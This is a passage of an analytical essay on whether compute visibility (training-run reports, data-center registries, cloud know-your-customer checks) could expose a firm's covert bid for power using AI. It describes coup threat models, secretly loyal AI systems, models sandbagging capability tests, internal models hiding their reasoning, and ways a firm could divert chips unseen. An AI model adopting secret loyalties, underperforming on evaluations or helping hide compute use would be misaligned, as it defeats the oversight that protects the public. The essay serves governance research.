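# Compute Visibility as a Check on Covert Private AI Power Grabs

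## What a firm would need, and what it would have to hide

Compute visibility is what people outside an AI company know about its computing capacity: who holds the chips, where they are, how many there are and what they are used for. "Compute" means that capacity, which consists mainly of specialised chips installed by the thousand in data centers. Advanced AI needs a great deal of it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, enough electricity for some 1.5 million American homes, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research institute Epoch AI. Several governments already attach legal duties to models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

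Some people hope that the amount of hardware involved would also expose a covert private power grab, meaning an attempt by a firm or its leaders to gain illegitimate control over a state or society using AI capabilities hidden from outsiders. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes in detail how a handful of people might do this. They reason that if the attempt needs an enormous number of chips, a firm could not prepare it unseen if it had to report large training runs and enter its sites in an official or public list of data centers (a data-center registry). The strength of this argument depends on whether outsiders would find out and whether finding out would constrain the firm. A government might learn everything and still act too late, or find that it depends on the company it ought to stop.

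### How companies build and run a frontier model

A frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, is a neural network. It uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. It learns its skills rather than having them programmed by hand. Developers begin with pretraining, in which the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, states that this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

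Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. People judge the outputs for some tasks, while automatic checks can judge mathematics or computer code. The developer chooses what to reward, and that choice has little effect on the amount of compute needed. A company that trained its model to put the law above its chief executive would need much the same chips as one that trained its model to do the reverse.

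The same chips can later run the finished model, which is called inference. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from the refining stage and from extra compute during inference, which lets a model work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. A firm with spare chips for inference therefore gets more work out of a given model and, up to a point, better work.

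Every company has to divide its chips among these jobs, a division called compute allocation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's 2025 split was roughly half research and development and half inference. Most of the research half goes to work other than the training runs that make the news. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, including about $500 million for the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and other research.

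A company may also keep a model to itself, at least for a while. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. They distinguish this from development because the system is already in use, for example to write the company's code or design its next experiments. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and the company may allow the system to do things no customer's chatbot is allowed to do, such as start training runs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal deployment, starts from the expectation that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them.

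### Counting compute

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one arithmetic step by a chip, such as a multiplication or an addition. Analysts measure training runs in total operations and chips in operations per second. A training-compute threshold is a total, such as 10^25 or 10^26 operations, above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Both the threshold and the duties vary from law to law.

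Chips also differ a good deal in speed, so a plain count of them is a poor measure of computing capacity. The usual measure is the H100-equivalent, which expresses a mixed fleet as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* data uses the H100 as its unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides the peak number of 8-bit operations (arithmetic on short, low-precision numbers) a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many of these operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

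No chip works at its peak all the time. Davidson and colleagues take an H100's peak as 2×10^15 operations a second and assume that 40% of this does useful work:

2×10^15 × 0.4 = 8×10^14 useful operations a second.

With that figure, anyone can convert a threshold into a number of chips and days. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 1.45 million H100s one day, or 100,000 of them two weeks. OpenAI's whole fleet, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, could in theory do it in about 20 hours.

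The simple conversion gives times closer to a minimum than an average, though, partly because it relies on 8-bit arithmetic. An H100 does only about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Denain and Wu estimated runs on a sibling of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. They used the 16-bit figure for most models and assumed 15 to 35% utilisation in pretraining, and less in reinforcement learning. Under those assumptions, the same run would need roughly two to five times as many chip-days.

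### The threat

Ordinary coups need people to drive the tanks, run the ministries and keep the electricity on, and any of them may refuse. In an April 2025 report, Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check once it surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. They were writing about systems far more capable than those of the time, and they make no claim about how many executives or officials would want to seize power. Their argument rests on three risk factors.

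One is AI loyal to institutional leaders. "Loyal" here means that training has produced a system that carries out one person's instructions where a human employee might refuse. This can happen without a plot. In one of their examples, a company trains an AI to do engineering work and follow every lawful instruction, and management rejects further ethical limits because they would reduce productivity. The AI will then help with things that are wrong but legal, which may include building a hidden allegiance into the next model.

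Davidson and colleagues call this risk factor secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve its users or the public while it advances the interests of a particular person or group. They mean something more flexible than a planted trigger that sets off a fixed response. In 2025 they thought it would be very hard to put such a loyalty into a prominent model without coworkers noticing, because the work took so many technical staff. They expect that obstacle to weaken once AI does the research, and each generation of secretly loyal systems could build the same loyalty into its successor.

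Exclusive access, where only a few people can use the most powerful capabilities, needs the least outside help. The two kinds of loyalty become most dangerous after governments and armies have adopted the AI, but exclusive access is dangerous even if they have not. One company could gain it by pulling far ahead of the others, or a chief executive could gain it within a company by demanding unmonitored use of the best model, citing productivity or legal risk. Senior figures could also direct more chips to their own projects. The resulting capabilities might stay secret for some time, since the leaders could instruct a loyal model to do badly on purpose in tests of its abilities.

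In their fictional scenario, Nathan Reeves heads a US government project to build superintelligence and replaces its human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. On the advice of an AI that only he can consult, he orders these systems to make every later system secretly loyal to him. The military's drones and tanks inherit this loyalty, and no outside body detects the change. When the President tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

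Reeves holds a public appointment, but a company founder could take the same early steps, and Davidson and colleagues regard leaders within AI projects as the most likely source of secret loyalties. A private firm has the extra problem of starting without an army. It could sell secretly loyal systems to the military, hack the military's autonomous weapons, or build its own force. Davidson and colleagues find a secret arsenal less plausible than a company that grows openly into an industrial giant and turns its factories to weapons when someone challenges it. In that case, most of the firm's strength would be visible.

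Compute matters to the argument because it can supply labour. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the largest AI company might have 100 million H100-equivalents by 2030, or roughly 10^23 operations a second using the conversion above. Estimates of the arithmetic a human brain performs run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. If AI matched experts while using no more computation than a brain, the company could run between one million and ten billion copies around the clock. The same calculation for OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025 gives 14,000 to 140 million. These ranges are too wide to settle much about numbers, and they depend mostly on the assumption of brain-like efficiency. But the calculation does explain why a person who meant to replace soldiers, officials and researchers would want a great many chips, for inference as much as for training.

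The threat remains even if alignment, the effort to make AI do what people intend, succeeds. An AI that reliably obeys its owner is safer in most hands, but it is also more useful to an owner who wants to seize power.

### What an outsider could learn

A firm that meant to take power would need chips, a very capable model, a way to use the model to advance its plan, and a small group to give the orders. An observer might learn about any one of these without learning about the others.

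The easiest fact to establish is that the chips exist. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so at least one other firm knows about it. Epoch AI estimates firms' computing capacity from company disclosures, press reports, power capacity and spending, but it cannot compel firms to answer. Its estimates are rough. For Google DeepMind, the likely range at the end of 2025 was about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A registry that recorded each site's owner, location, power and capacity would narrow such ranges.

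The models' capability is harder to determine. A report that a training run used 10^26 operations is some evidence of it, but that evidence gets weaker every year because developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by about a factor of three each year.

A firm's internal use of its models may leave no outward sign. When a company sells access to a system, customers complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper point out that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so regulators cannot independently establish which internal systems exist, what they can do or what work they perform.

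It is even easier to hide who directs the models. Suppose two companies have identical data centers and run the same model on AI research around the clock. Their electricity bills would be the same even if several hundred employees gave the instructions at one company and colleagues reviewed the logs, while at the other the chief executive alone gave the instructions and nobody kept a log.

Training-run reports and data-center registries mainly provide evidence that chips exist, though a training report also gives a clue about capability. Neither shows how the chips are used or who directs that use unless the law requires much more than a count of operations and an address.

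A firm could build a hidden data center, but it would have to conceal the chip purchases, the construction and the power supply. It could instead put a known data center to a hidden use, which would leave it nothing physical to conceal. Suppose a company with OpenAI's estimated fleet quietly set aside 5% of it, or about 87,000 H100-equivalents. That is less than a tenth of the width of Epoch AI's uncertainty range for OpenAI, and enough on the simple conversion to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 17 days. Even a perfect registry would not show the change, because the chips, their owner and their address would stay the same. If the firm used those chips to train a new model past a legal threshold, it would have to report the run or break the law, but running a model it already had would involve no training run to report.

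## The case that compute reporting would expose a secret bid for power

People who favour compute reporting argue that chips are the one ingredient of advanced AI that a government can find, count and withhold. A firm preparing to seize power would have to hide a great deal of hardware or lie about it, and either would expose it to people it does not control. A registry of chips does not reveal who gives an AI system its orders, and supporters rarely claim that it would.

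Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) gave the first full statement of the idea in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted to help governments oversee AI in general, and worried more about careless developers and malicious users than about a company's own leaders. The link to power grabs is clearer in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which argues that governments' ignorance of the AI inside companies would help anyone planning a coup to act quickly and secretly. If that is right, reports that reduce this ignorance should make a coup slower and harder to conceal.

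### Four properties of compute

An AI developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Once someone publishes data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and nobody has a good way to measure skill. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that they are useful because they are detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and have a concentrated supply chain.

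Large AI data centers are detectable because they take up space and use a lot of electricity. In early 2024 the largest AI supercomputers had tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts. A cluster of 20,000 H100s announced by Amazon's cloud business would have needed more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A large site can cost several billion dollars, and its owner needs permits and an electricity allocation. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023. A firm planning a power grab would therefore have to deal with planners, builders and a utility that have no stake in its plan. An owner might still put a site underground or inside another industrial building, though Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden that way.

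Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by disconnecting it. Ideas are harder to restrict, as the US government found in the 1970s when it tried and failed to limit access to RSA, an encryption algorithm. If a firm rents its chips, the owner can cut off its access. Excludability gives much less protection against a firm that owns its data centers, because the firm decides who may use the chips. A government would have to seize them, order the firm to stop, or cut off its supply of new ones. Chips also do one job at a time, so any that a chief executive moves to a private project are no longer available to customers or researchers, and somebody may notice the shortage.

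The third property, quantifiability, allows a regulator to turn a list of chips into a limit on what a firm could have done. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and reports a single training run of 10^26 operations in a 90-day quarter. At the useful speed assumed earlier, its chips could have performed

100,000 × 8×10^14 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 6.2×10^26 operations.

The reported run accounts for about a sixth of that, and the regulator can ask about the rest. Sastry and colleagues compare this with nuclear material accounting, in which inspectors track who produces uranium and where it goes. They acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because advanced AI has many more uses than enriched uranium. A large remainder is also normal, because only a small share of research compute goes into final training runs, so an unexplained five-sixths would be a reason to ask questions but not proof of anything.

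Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML made. Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-center graphics processors, the main type of AI chip. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry in which chipmakers, sellers and resellers would record every transfer. Auditors could then compare the number of chips a firm declared with the number its suppliers had shipped to it. The firm could not easily evade this check by making untraceable "ghost chips" of its own, because an advanced chip factory is so hard to build.

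These properties make oversight feasible, which is the main reason *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives for focusing on compute. Feasibility is a reason to watch chips rather than the other ingredients, but it does not show that watching chips is enough.

### How the reports would work

Sastry and colleagues want governments to monitor how models are developed as well as how they are used, since one copy of a finished model can run on a small amount of hardware that is very hard to trace. They add that a dangerous model can do harm even if its developer never releases it, and that internal use may be worse because the model could have easier access to private code and its own weights. Training is the stage that needs the most hardware in one place, so they propose that both the developer and its cloud provider report large training runs.

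*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes a training-compute threshold as an "initial filter" that a government can use to identify which training runs deserve attention. More training compute tends to improve a model's performance on its training objective, which tends to make the model more capable, which in turn tends to increase risk. None of these links is exact, so Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk. They argue that crossing the threshold should lead to notification, tests and a risk assessment, and that the results should determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society.

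Although training compute is a crude measure of a model's capability, a company can estimate it before a run starts, so a regulator need not wait for the model to exist. Outsiders can check it without seeing the model's code or data. A developer can tune a model to score badly on a particular test, but training with fewer operations and the same methods usually produces a weaker model. As methods improve, however, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so any fixed threshold becomes less effective.

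The next step is to collect the same facts from someone other than the developer. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose a method borrowed from banking. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers who buy very large amounts of compute, keep records, and report any customer who matches a high-risk profile set by the government. The companies already hold much of this information because they bill by the chip-hour, and they can convert chip-hours into operations.

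*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) develops this into a check on what AI developers tell the government. It extends the check to companies that use their own data centers, so that a firm could not avoid it by calling its work internal. The paper also anticipates that a developer could avoid a report by training a model in stages with different providers, as bank customers sometimes split one large transaction into several small ones. Each provider should therefore track how fast a customer is using compute as well as the total, since a high enough rate suggests a large run even if no single provider hosts all of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) is stricter and would require providers to log all use under verified identities and refuse above-threshold compute to anyone they had not verified.

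Egan and Heim excluded large-scale inference from their scheme. That was reasonable for a proposal about developing new models, but it means a firm could run an old model for a new purpose without triggering the checks.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how one country might build a complete system of compute oversight in stages. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier runs, and might later need approval for them. Auditors of the largest data centers would receive anonymised usage reports. They might also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, where a late or missing response could mean that a chip was busy with an undeclared run. Inspectors would eventually compare the reports with the hardware on site. The government could bar companies that refused to take part from accumulating the advanced chips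 that a frontier run requires. Belfield expects the rules and the difficulty of getting chips together to discourage secret runs.

### Why a false report would be hard to keep up

The argument from deterrence goes further than Belfield's, and most of it comes from Heim, Fist and colleagues. Suppose a chief executive wants to train a model loyal only to him. If the law doesn't require compute reports, he only has to keep quiet. If it does, he has to leave out the run or file a false figure to hide it, and a prosecutor could act on that offence without proving that he was planning to seize power.

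He would also need more help, because engineers schedule the run, finance staff pay for the chips and electricity, and somebody prepares the report. If each participant independently had a 5% chance of exposing the lie, a group of five would keep the secret about 77% of the time, but a group of 50 would do so only about 8% of the time. The 5% is illustrative, and real conspirators influence one another, but involving more people would still make the lie harder to hide.

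Governments could make it easier for insiders to report secret AI projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends secure, anonymous reporting channels and suggests guaranteeing asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It also proposes sting operations to catch researchers willing to join an illegal project and chip owners willing to rent to one. A plotter who knew of these operations would have reason to distrust new recruits.

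Suppliers' records are the part of the check that a firm can least control. A cloud provider knows how many chip-hours it sold, and a chipmaker knows what it shipped. If a developer reports a small run but its provider's bills imply a large one, the regulator has a discrepancy to investigate even without a whistleblower.

Compute reporting works as a check only if the compute provider is independent of the developer. Heim, Fist and colleagues warn that the two have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports when they are the same company or close partners. For such cases they recommend extra outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme, and possibly rules that require more separation between providers and their customers. Google builds data centers for its own AI, and in 2024 OpenAI had close financial ties with Microsoft, as Anthropic did with Amazon.

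Someone who expects to end up in charge of the government also has little reason to fear a fine due in two years or a prison sentence he thinks he can cancel. The threat of being discovered while he still needs something from other people, such as the next shipment of chips, could change his plans. Belfield's proposal to make chip supply conditional on compliance therefore suits this case better than an ordinary penalty.

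Reliably obedient AI would weaken the part of the argument that relies on insiders to expose the plan. If AI systems can write the training code, run the cluster and draft the reports, the executive needs fewer accomplices, and obedient systems will not leak the plan to a journalist. As AI gets better at replacing a firm's staff, the case depends more on evidence from outside the firm, such as the records that the power company and the chipmaker would still have.

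### Insurance against two kinds of failure

Supporters can also defend compute reporting as insurance, because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. The danger is an AI that pursues its own aims if alignment fails, or an owner whose AI does whatever he asks if it succeeds. Large amounts of compute make both dangers worse, so a government could start collecting reports before deciding which is worse. Heim and Koessler come close to this argument when they write that more capable models may pose greater risks through either misuse or misaligned objectives.

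Egan and Heim note that an AI system might try to rent compute for itself, for instance to run more copies, and they want providers to confirm that every large customer is a legitimate legal entity. The same check could also catch an executive who rents chips through a shell company, if it identifies the customer's real owners.

The burden of reporting looks small because it would fall on so few organisations. Heim and Koessler put the rental cost of a 10^26-operation run at about $70 million in 2024, a price that excluded universities and most start-ups. Sastry and colleagues estimate that high-end data-center AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a registry could leave out almost every computer in the world.

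A government record of where the leading firms keep their compute and how much they use would also attract spies. Sastry and colleagues warn that giving the state more control over compute could tempt powerful actors, including corporations, to use that control for their own ends. A firm with political ambitions could learn a lot about its rivals from a friendly regulator.

Compute reporting protects better against an AI escaping its developer's control than against a company leader using an obedient AI to seize power. If an AI escapes, the company's leaders are among the victims and have good reason to report honestly. If a leader is the plotter, the person responsible for the report is the one it ought to expose. Records also help investigators trace an incident, which would be valuable after an AI accident but nearly useless after a successful coup. Compute reporting is still worth having,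 but it helps against a plotting leader only if evidence from someone else arrives early.

### The American attempt

The United States briefly had rules that covered both training runs and hardware. President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to notify the government when they trained, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what their safety tests had found.

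Separately, companies had to report the existence, location and total computing power of any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed. The duty covered clusters whose machines sat in a single data center, had network links faster than 100 gigabits a second, and could together perform more than 10^20 operations a second, which is about 50,000 H100s at the chip's peak of 2×10^15. On the simple conversion, such a cluster could finish a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. Heim, Fist and colleagues give a more cautious estimate of around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, which means the same run would take this cluster three to four months.

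The cluster duty was arguably the more useful of the two for detecting a power grab. It applied whether the chips trained models or ran them, so a firm with a huge cluster that only ran an existing model would still have had to declare it. But Heim, Fist and colleagues point out that its high threshold would have missed some clusters capable of training frontier models.

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), proposed that September by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would have made these duties routine. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes quarterly reports that would include plans for the next six months. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations and 10^20 operations a second but raised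 the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second. Companies would also have had to answer the bureau's follow-up questions, according to *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*, a note by the law firm Steptoe. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the government demand information from industry.

The requirement to report plans for the next six months mattered because a large company can start and finish a run between two quarterly reports. A firm planning such a run would have had to disclose it beforehand or lie.

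The deterrence argument depends on a cross-check that the American system lacked. Heim, Fist and colleagues noted that the order provided no method for verifying what AI developers reported. Its requirement that cloud companies identify customers and report their large runs applied only to foreign customers, so the government would have learned about an American firm's domestic runs mainly from the firm itself. The rule was still a proposal when President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the laws that firms face today have other origins.

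### What the case assumes

Belfield concedes that the proposals would be much less compelling if scaling laws failed, algorithms improved sharply or developers learned to spread training across many sites. A bid for power by a firm's own leaders adds further conditions. For compute reporting to expose it, all of the following need to be true, or nearly so:

- The attempt requires so much compute that the firm crosses a reporting threshold, and training compute remains a fair guide to what a model can do.
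- The firm cannot hide a large site, or get the same result from many small ones.
- The plan involves something reportable, such as a new training run or a new cluster, and does not rely entirely on models and chips that the government already knows about.
- The law requires firms to disclose enough about internal use to distinguish ordinary research from private work for the chief executive.
- Outsiders can check those disclosures against records that the firm does not control, from suppliers who are not its partners in the scheme.
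- Deceiving the regulator still takes a fair number of people, even when obedient AI does most of the firm's work.
- Somebody with the authority to intervene receives the warning, understands it and acts while the firm still depends on others.

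## The case that compute figures would miss it

Critics of compute reporting object that even if large data centers are hard to hide, a leading AI company has no need to hide them. It trains new models and serves millions of customers, so it has a lawful explanation for as many chips as it can buy. It could register every site, report every new training run and still give part of its capacity to a private project.

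### How lawful business gives cover

The existence of a secret weapons plant, by contrast, is evidence of its purpose. In September 2009 the leaders of the United States, France and Britain announced that Iran had been secretly building a second uranium-enrichment plant near Qom (Arms Control Association, *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, 2009). President Barack Obama argued that "the size and configuration of this facility is inconsistent with a peaceful program" (White House, *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility*, 2009).

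*Qom Q As*, a US government question-and-answer sheet available from the Institute for Science and International Security, helps explain the remark about size. The Qom plant could have made about one weapon's worth of highly enriched uranium a year. Iran had designed its main plant, at Natanz, to hold 54,000 centrifuges to fuel one power station. The Qom plant was far too small to do that, which left few peaceful reasons to build it. Its size did not prove that Iran was making a bomb, though, and US intelligence agencies still judged that Iran had halted its weapons programme.

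No such mismatch exposes an AI data center, because a larger site can serve more customers or train a better model, and a smaller one can do the same work on a smaller scale.

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such ambiguity affects arms control by comparing 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. It looks at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses (distinguishability) and how widely armies and the civilian economy use each technology (integration). States reached almost no agreements on technologies that were both hard to distinguish and widely used, such as drones and cyber weapons. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, but its uses are narrow, so states could let inspectors in without exposing much else. Inspecting an AI company's data center could expose trade secrets and customers'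 work.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) puts AI computing clusters somewhere between missile silos, which satellites can find and count, and biotechnology, where one fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Outsiders can see the buildings, power and cooling a cluster needs, but the same machines may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

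Both of these works are about agreements between rival states. A private firm has less protection, because its own government can pass a law requiring it to hand over records, without negotiating a treaty. But officials still have to know which records to ask for, and a list of sites and chips does little to help them with that.

### Why internal use gives off so few signals

An internal model doesn't get the complaints, outside tests and press coverage that follow a public release, because nearly everyone who can examine it is an employee or works under an agreement with the company. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee internal systems, but only oversight could force companies to provide it. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where US inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with drug trials, where companies must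 submit their plans before testing begins.

Public release also gives regulators a convenient time to ask questions. An internal system may change every week as staff retrain it or connect it to other systems, so a description filed in January may be wrong by March.

Companies also have ordinary reasons for secrecy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* gives early examples of unreleased models: OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a forum post, suggests that a firm making very rapid progress might keep quiet to prevent rivals from racing harder or the government from shutting it down or nationalising it. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the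 gap between internal and public models to grow because preparing a model for release takes work that doesn't speed up the company's own research. An unreleased model is therefore weak evidence of a plot, since an honest firm would probably have one too.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that both companies already had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that people at both were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. It also pointed to public evidence, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude and a hack of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by unreleased models.

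This partly supports the critics, because the news came from people and published results, not from chip counts. But it also shows that outsiders can learn about internal models. The worry is that a plotter would behave differently. Anthropic had good reason to publicise a famous proof, but an executive using a model to gain power would publish nothing. A private project might also involve only five people, far fewer than evidently knew about these models.

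Patel proposes restoring the missing signals by barring a company from using a model to build its successor until the public has used that model for at least 90 days. Outsiders would then learn something about each model before it produced the next. The rule would do less to stop an executive from using the model for persuasion or cyberattacks, since it restricts only work on successors. Patel also accepts that the public version might refuse to help with advanced AI research, so outsiders could be testing a more limited system than the one the company uses internally.

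### The Apollo Research primer

*AI Behind Closed Doors*, an April 2025 paper by Charlotte Stix and colleagues, mostly at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, gives the fullest account of this problem. It describes two dangers. An AI could escape human control, or people inside a company could gather power that outsiders neither detect nor restrain, even though the AI does what those people want.

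They call the main route to this second danger an internal intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors, which then make further improvements faster still. Their worked example starts from the threefold yearly saving in compute mentioned earlier, and supposes that AI researchers raise it to ninefold. The time *t*, in years, needed to make one ordinary year's progress is then given by

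9^*t* = 3, so *t* = 0.5.

The company makes a year's progress in six months. Stix and colleagues describe this as tripling the rate of progress, but on the usual exponential measure the rate only doubles. If it tripled, yearly progress would be a factor of 27 instead of 3, and a year's progress would take four months.

All this progress could come from software. Stix and colleagues argue that outsiders have so far relied on new hardware as a sign of advancing capability, and that a software-driven explosion might need little of it. A data-center registry could show the same sites and chips before and after. The argument's weak point is its assumption that research can keep accelerating on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Experiments already use a large share of research compute, and if they turn out to be the bottleneck, the firm would have to buy more chips or take them from its customers.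 The registry would catch the purchases, but chips taken from customers would appear only in compute allocation figures.

Stix and colleagues give a hypothetical example of deliberate misuse in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next AI system. The group may intend from the start to use it for themselves, or they may drift into doing so. The system writes persuasive material, predicts people's psychological weaknesses and plans complicated schemes, work that once required many helpers and left a paper trail. If the armed forces depend on the company's AI, the group could then attempt a coup, for instance by exploiting a secret loyalty. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that they had little public evidence about how companies use their internal systems.

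The paper cites other dangerous industries in the United States to show that governments can regulate a product before anyone sells it. A laboratory must register with the health department before it possesses certain pathogens and toxins, and the Attorney General assesses the security risk. A company that wants to test-market a new chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency the maximum quantity and how many people may be exposed. The Federal Aviation Administration lets a manufacturer fly an experimental aircraft only for approved purposes and in approved areas. A test reactor needs a construction permit and an operating licence even if it never sells electricity.

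These examples are a response to the objection that regulators should not inspect something a company has not released, but they are less helpful for judging purpose. An inspector can identify a pathogen in a freezer, whereas the same AI model can be used to write software or to plan a smear campaign. The pathogen rules come closest to what guarding against a power grab would require, because they require checks on the people who handle the material as well as on the material itself.

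Stix and colleagues recommend that companies test models for dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour before using them internally, and write down who may use each model and for what. A technical team would enforce the limits. An oversight board of outside experts, or eventually government officials, would decide whether internal use could begin and could review usage every day, with automatic alerts for unusual access. Each company would send test results and its usage rules to selected government agencies and prepare emergency plans with them. Stix and colleagues also call for new "coup evaluations", which would test whether a model is able and inclined to help someone seize power.

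Usage logs could reveal activity that a chip count would miss, such as a chief executive working alone with the best model for weeks. But companies would run the plan themselves, so a chief executive who wanted to seize power could decline to set up the board, or fill it with friends. Stix and colleagues admit that an outside board can fail if others have the power to overrule or disband it, and cite OpenAI's earlier board as evidence. They leave open whether governments should impose such rules.

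### What evaluators get to see

If officials ignored chips and tested the models directly, as a critic of compute reporting could suggest, the company would still decide which model outside evaluators receive, when they receive it and how much access they have. A high score shows that a model has a capability, but a low score may mean either that the model lacks the capability or that the test failed to bring it out. The company may also have a stronger version that the evaluators never see, and it could keep that version hidden without lying if no one asked about it.

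*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies explain how their internal models relate to their public ones, for example whether one is a smaller or specially trained version of the other. Companies would also describe any large differences in ability, in areas such as cyberattack. Outsiders could then judge how far tests of a public model apply to an internal one, though they would still be relying on the company's account.

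Successful alignment would improve the company's knowledge of its models without necessarily improving anyone else's. Mills's sources described internal models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations, so a company may not fully understand its own models. A reliably obedient model would be candid with its owner, but whether it was candid with an evaluator would depend on what its owner wanted.

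### What capacity figures can still do

Those who favour visibility can accept most of this and still want the figures, because inspectors can use them to decide where to look. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sets out a two-step approach to verifying compliance with international rules on large training runs. Inspectors first exclude computing equipment that could not support such a run, then check how the owners of the rest are using it. Applied to private power grabs, the first step would narrow the world's companies to a short list for closer inspection.

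A mandatory registry of large data centers would also make an unlisted one evidence of wrongdoing, much as the plant at Qom was. That would push a plotter towards registered sites, where inspectors at least know the address.

Changes in the figures can also provide leads. Charnock and colleagues argue that a shift of compute and staff towards internal use can indicate how quickly a company is automating its own research. They propose that companies report the monthly average share of internal inference used by models doing sensitive work, such as AI research. These reports could alarm competitors into speeding up, so they suggest that regulators receive the detailed figures in confidence.

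A shift in a firm's compute towards internal use is weak evidence of a plot if honest firms often make the same shift. Suppose that one firm in 1,000 is plotting, and that in a given year nine in ten plotting firms and half of honest firms would move compute towards internal use. Seeing the shift raises the probability of a plot from 0.1% to about 0.18%. The numbers are invented, but any pattern that is common among honest firms will have a similarly small effect. A regulator that waited for a suspicious change before inspecting would waste most of its visits on honest firms and might never visit one that was plotting. With only a handful of companies on the list, it would do better to inspect all of them regularly and use changes in the figures to decide what to ask.

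Daley similarly calls training compute a "feasible warning indicator, not capability itself". Large runs need chips, power and coordination, so they can leave evidence before a model is finished. The warning is useful only if it arrives before the developer has trained and copied the model.

### Evidence that would favour each side

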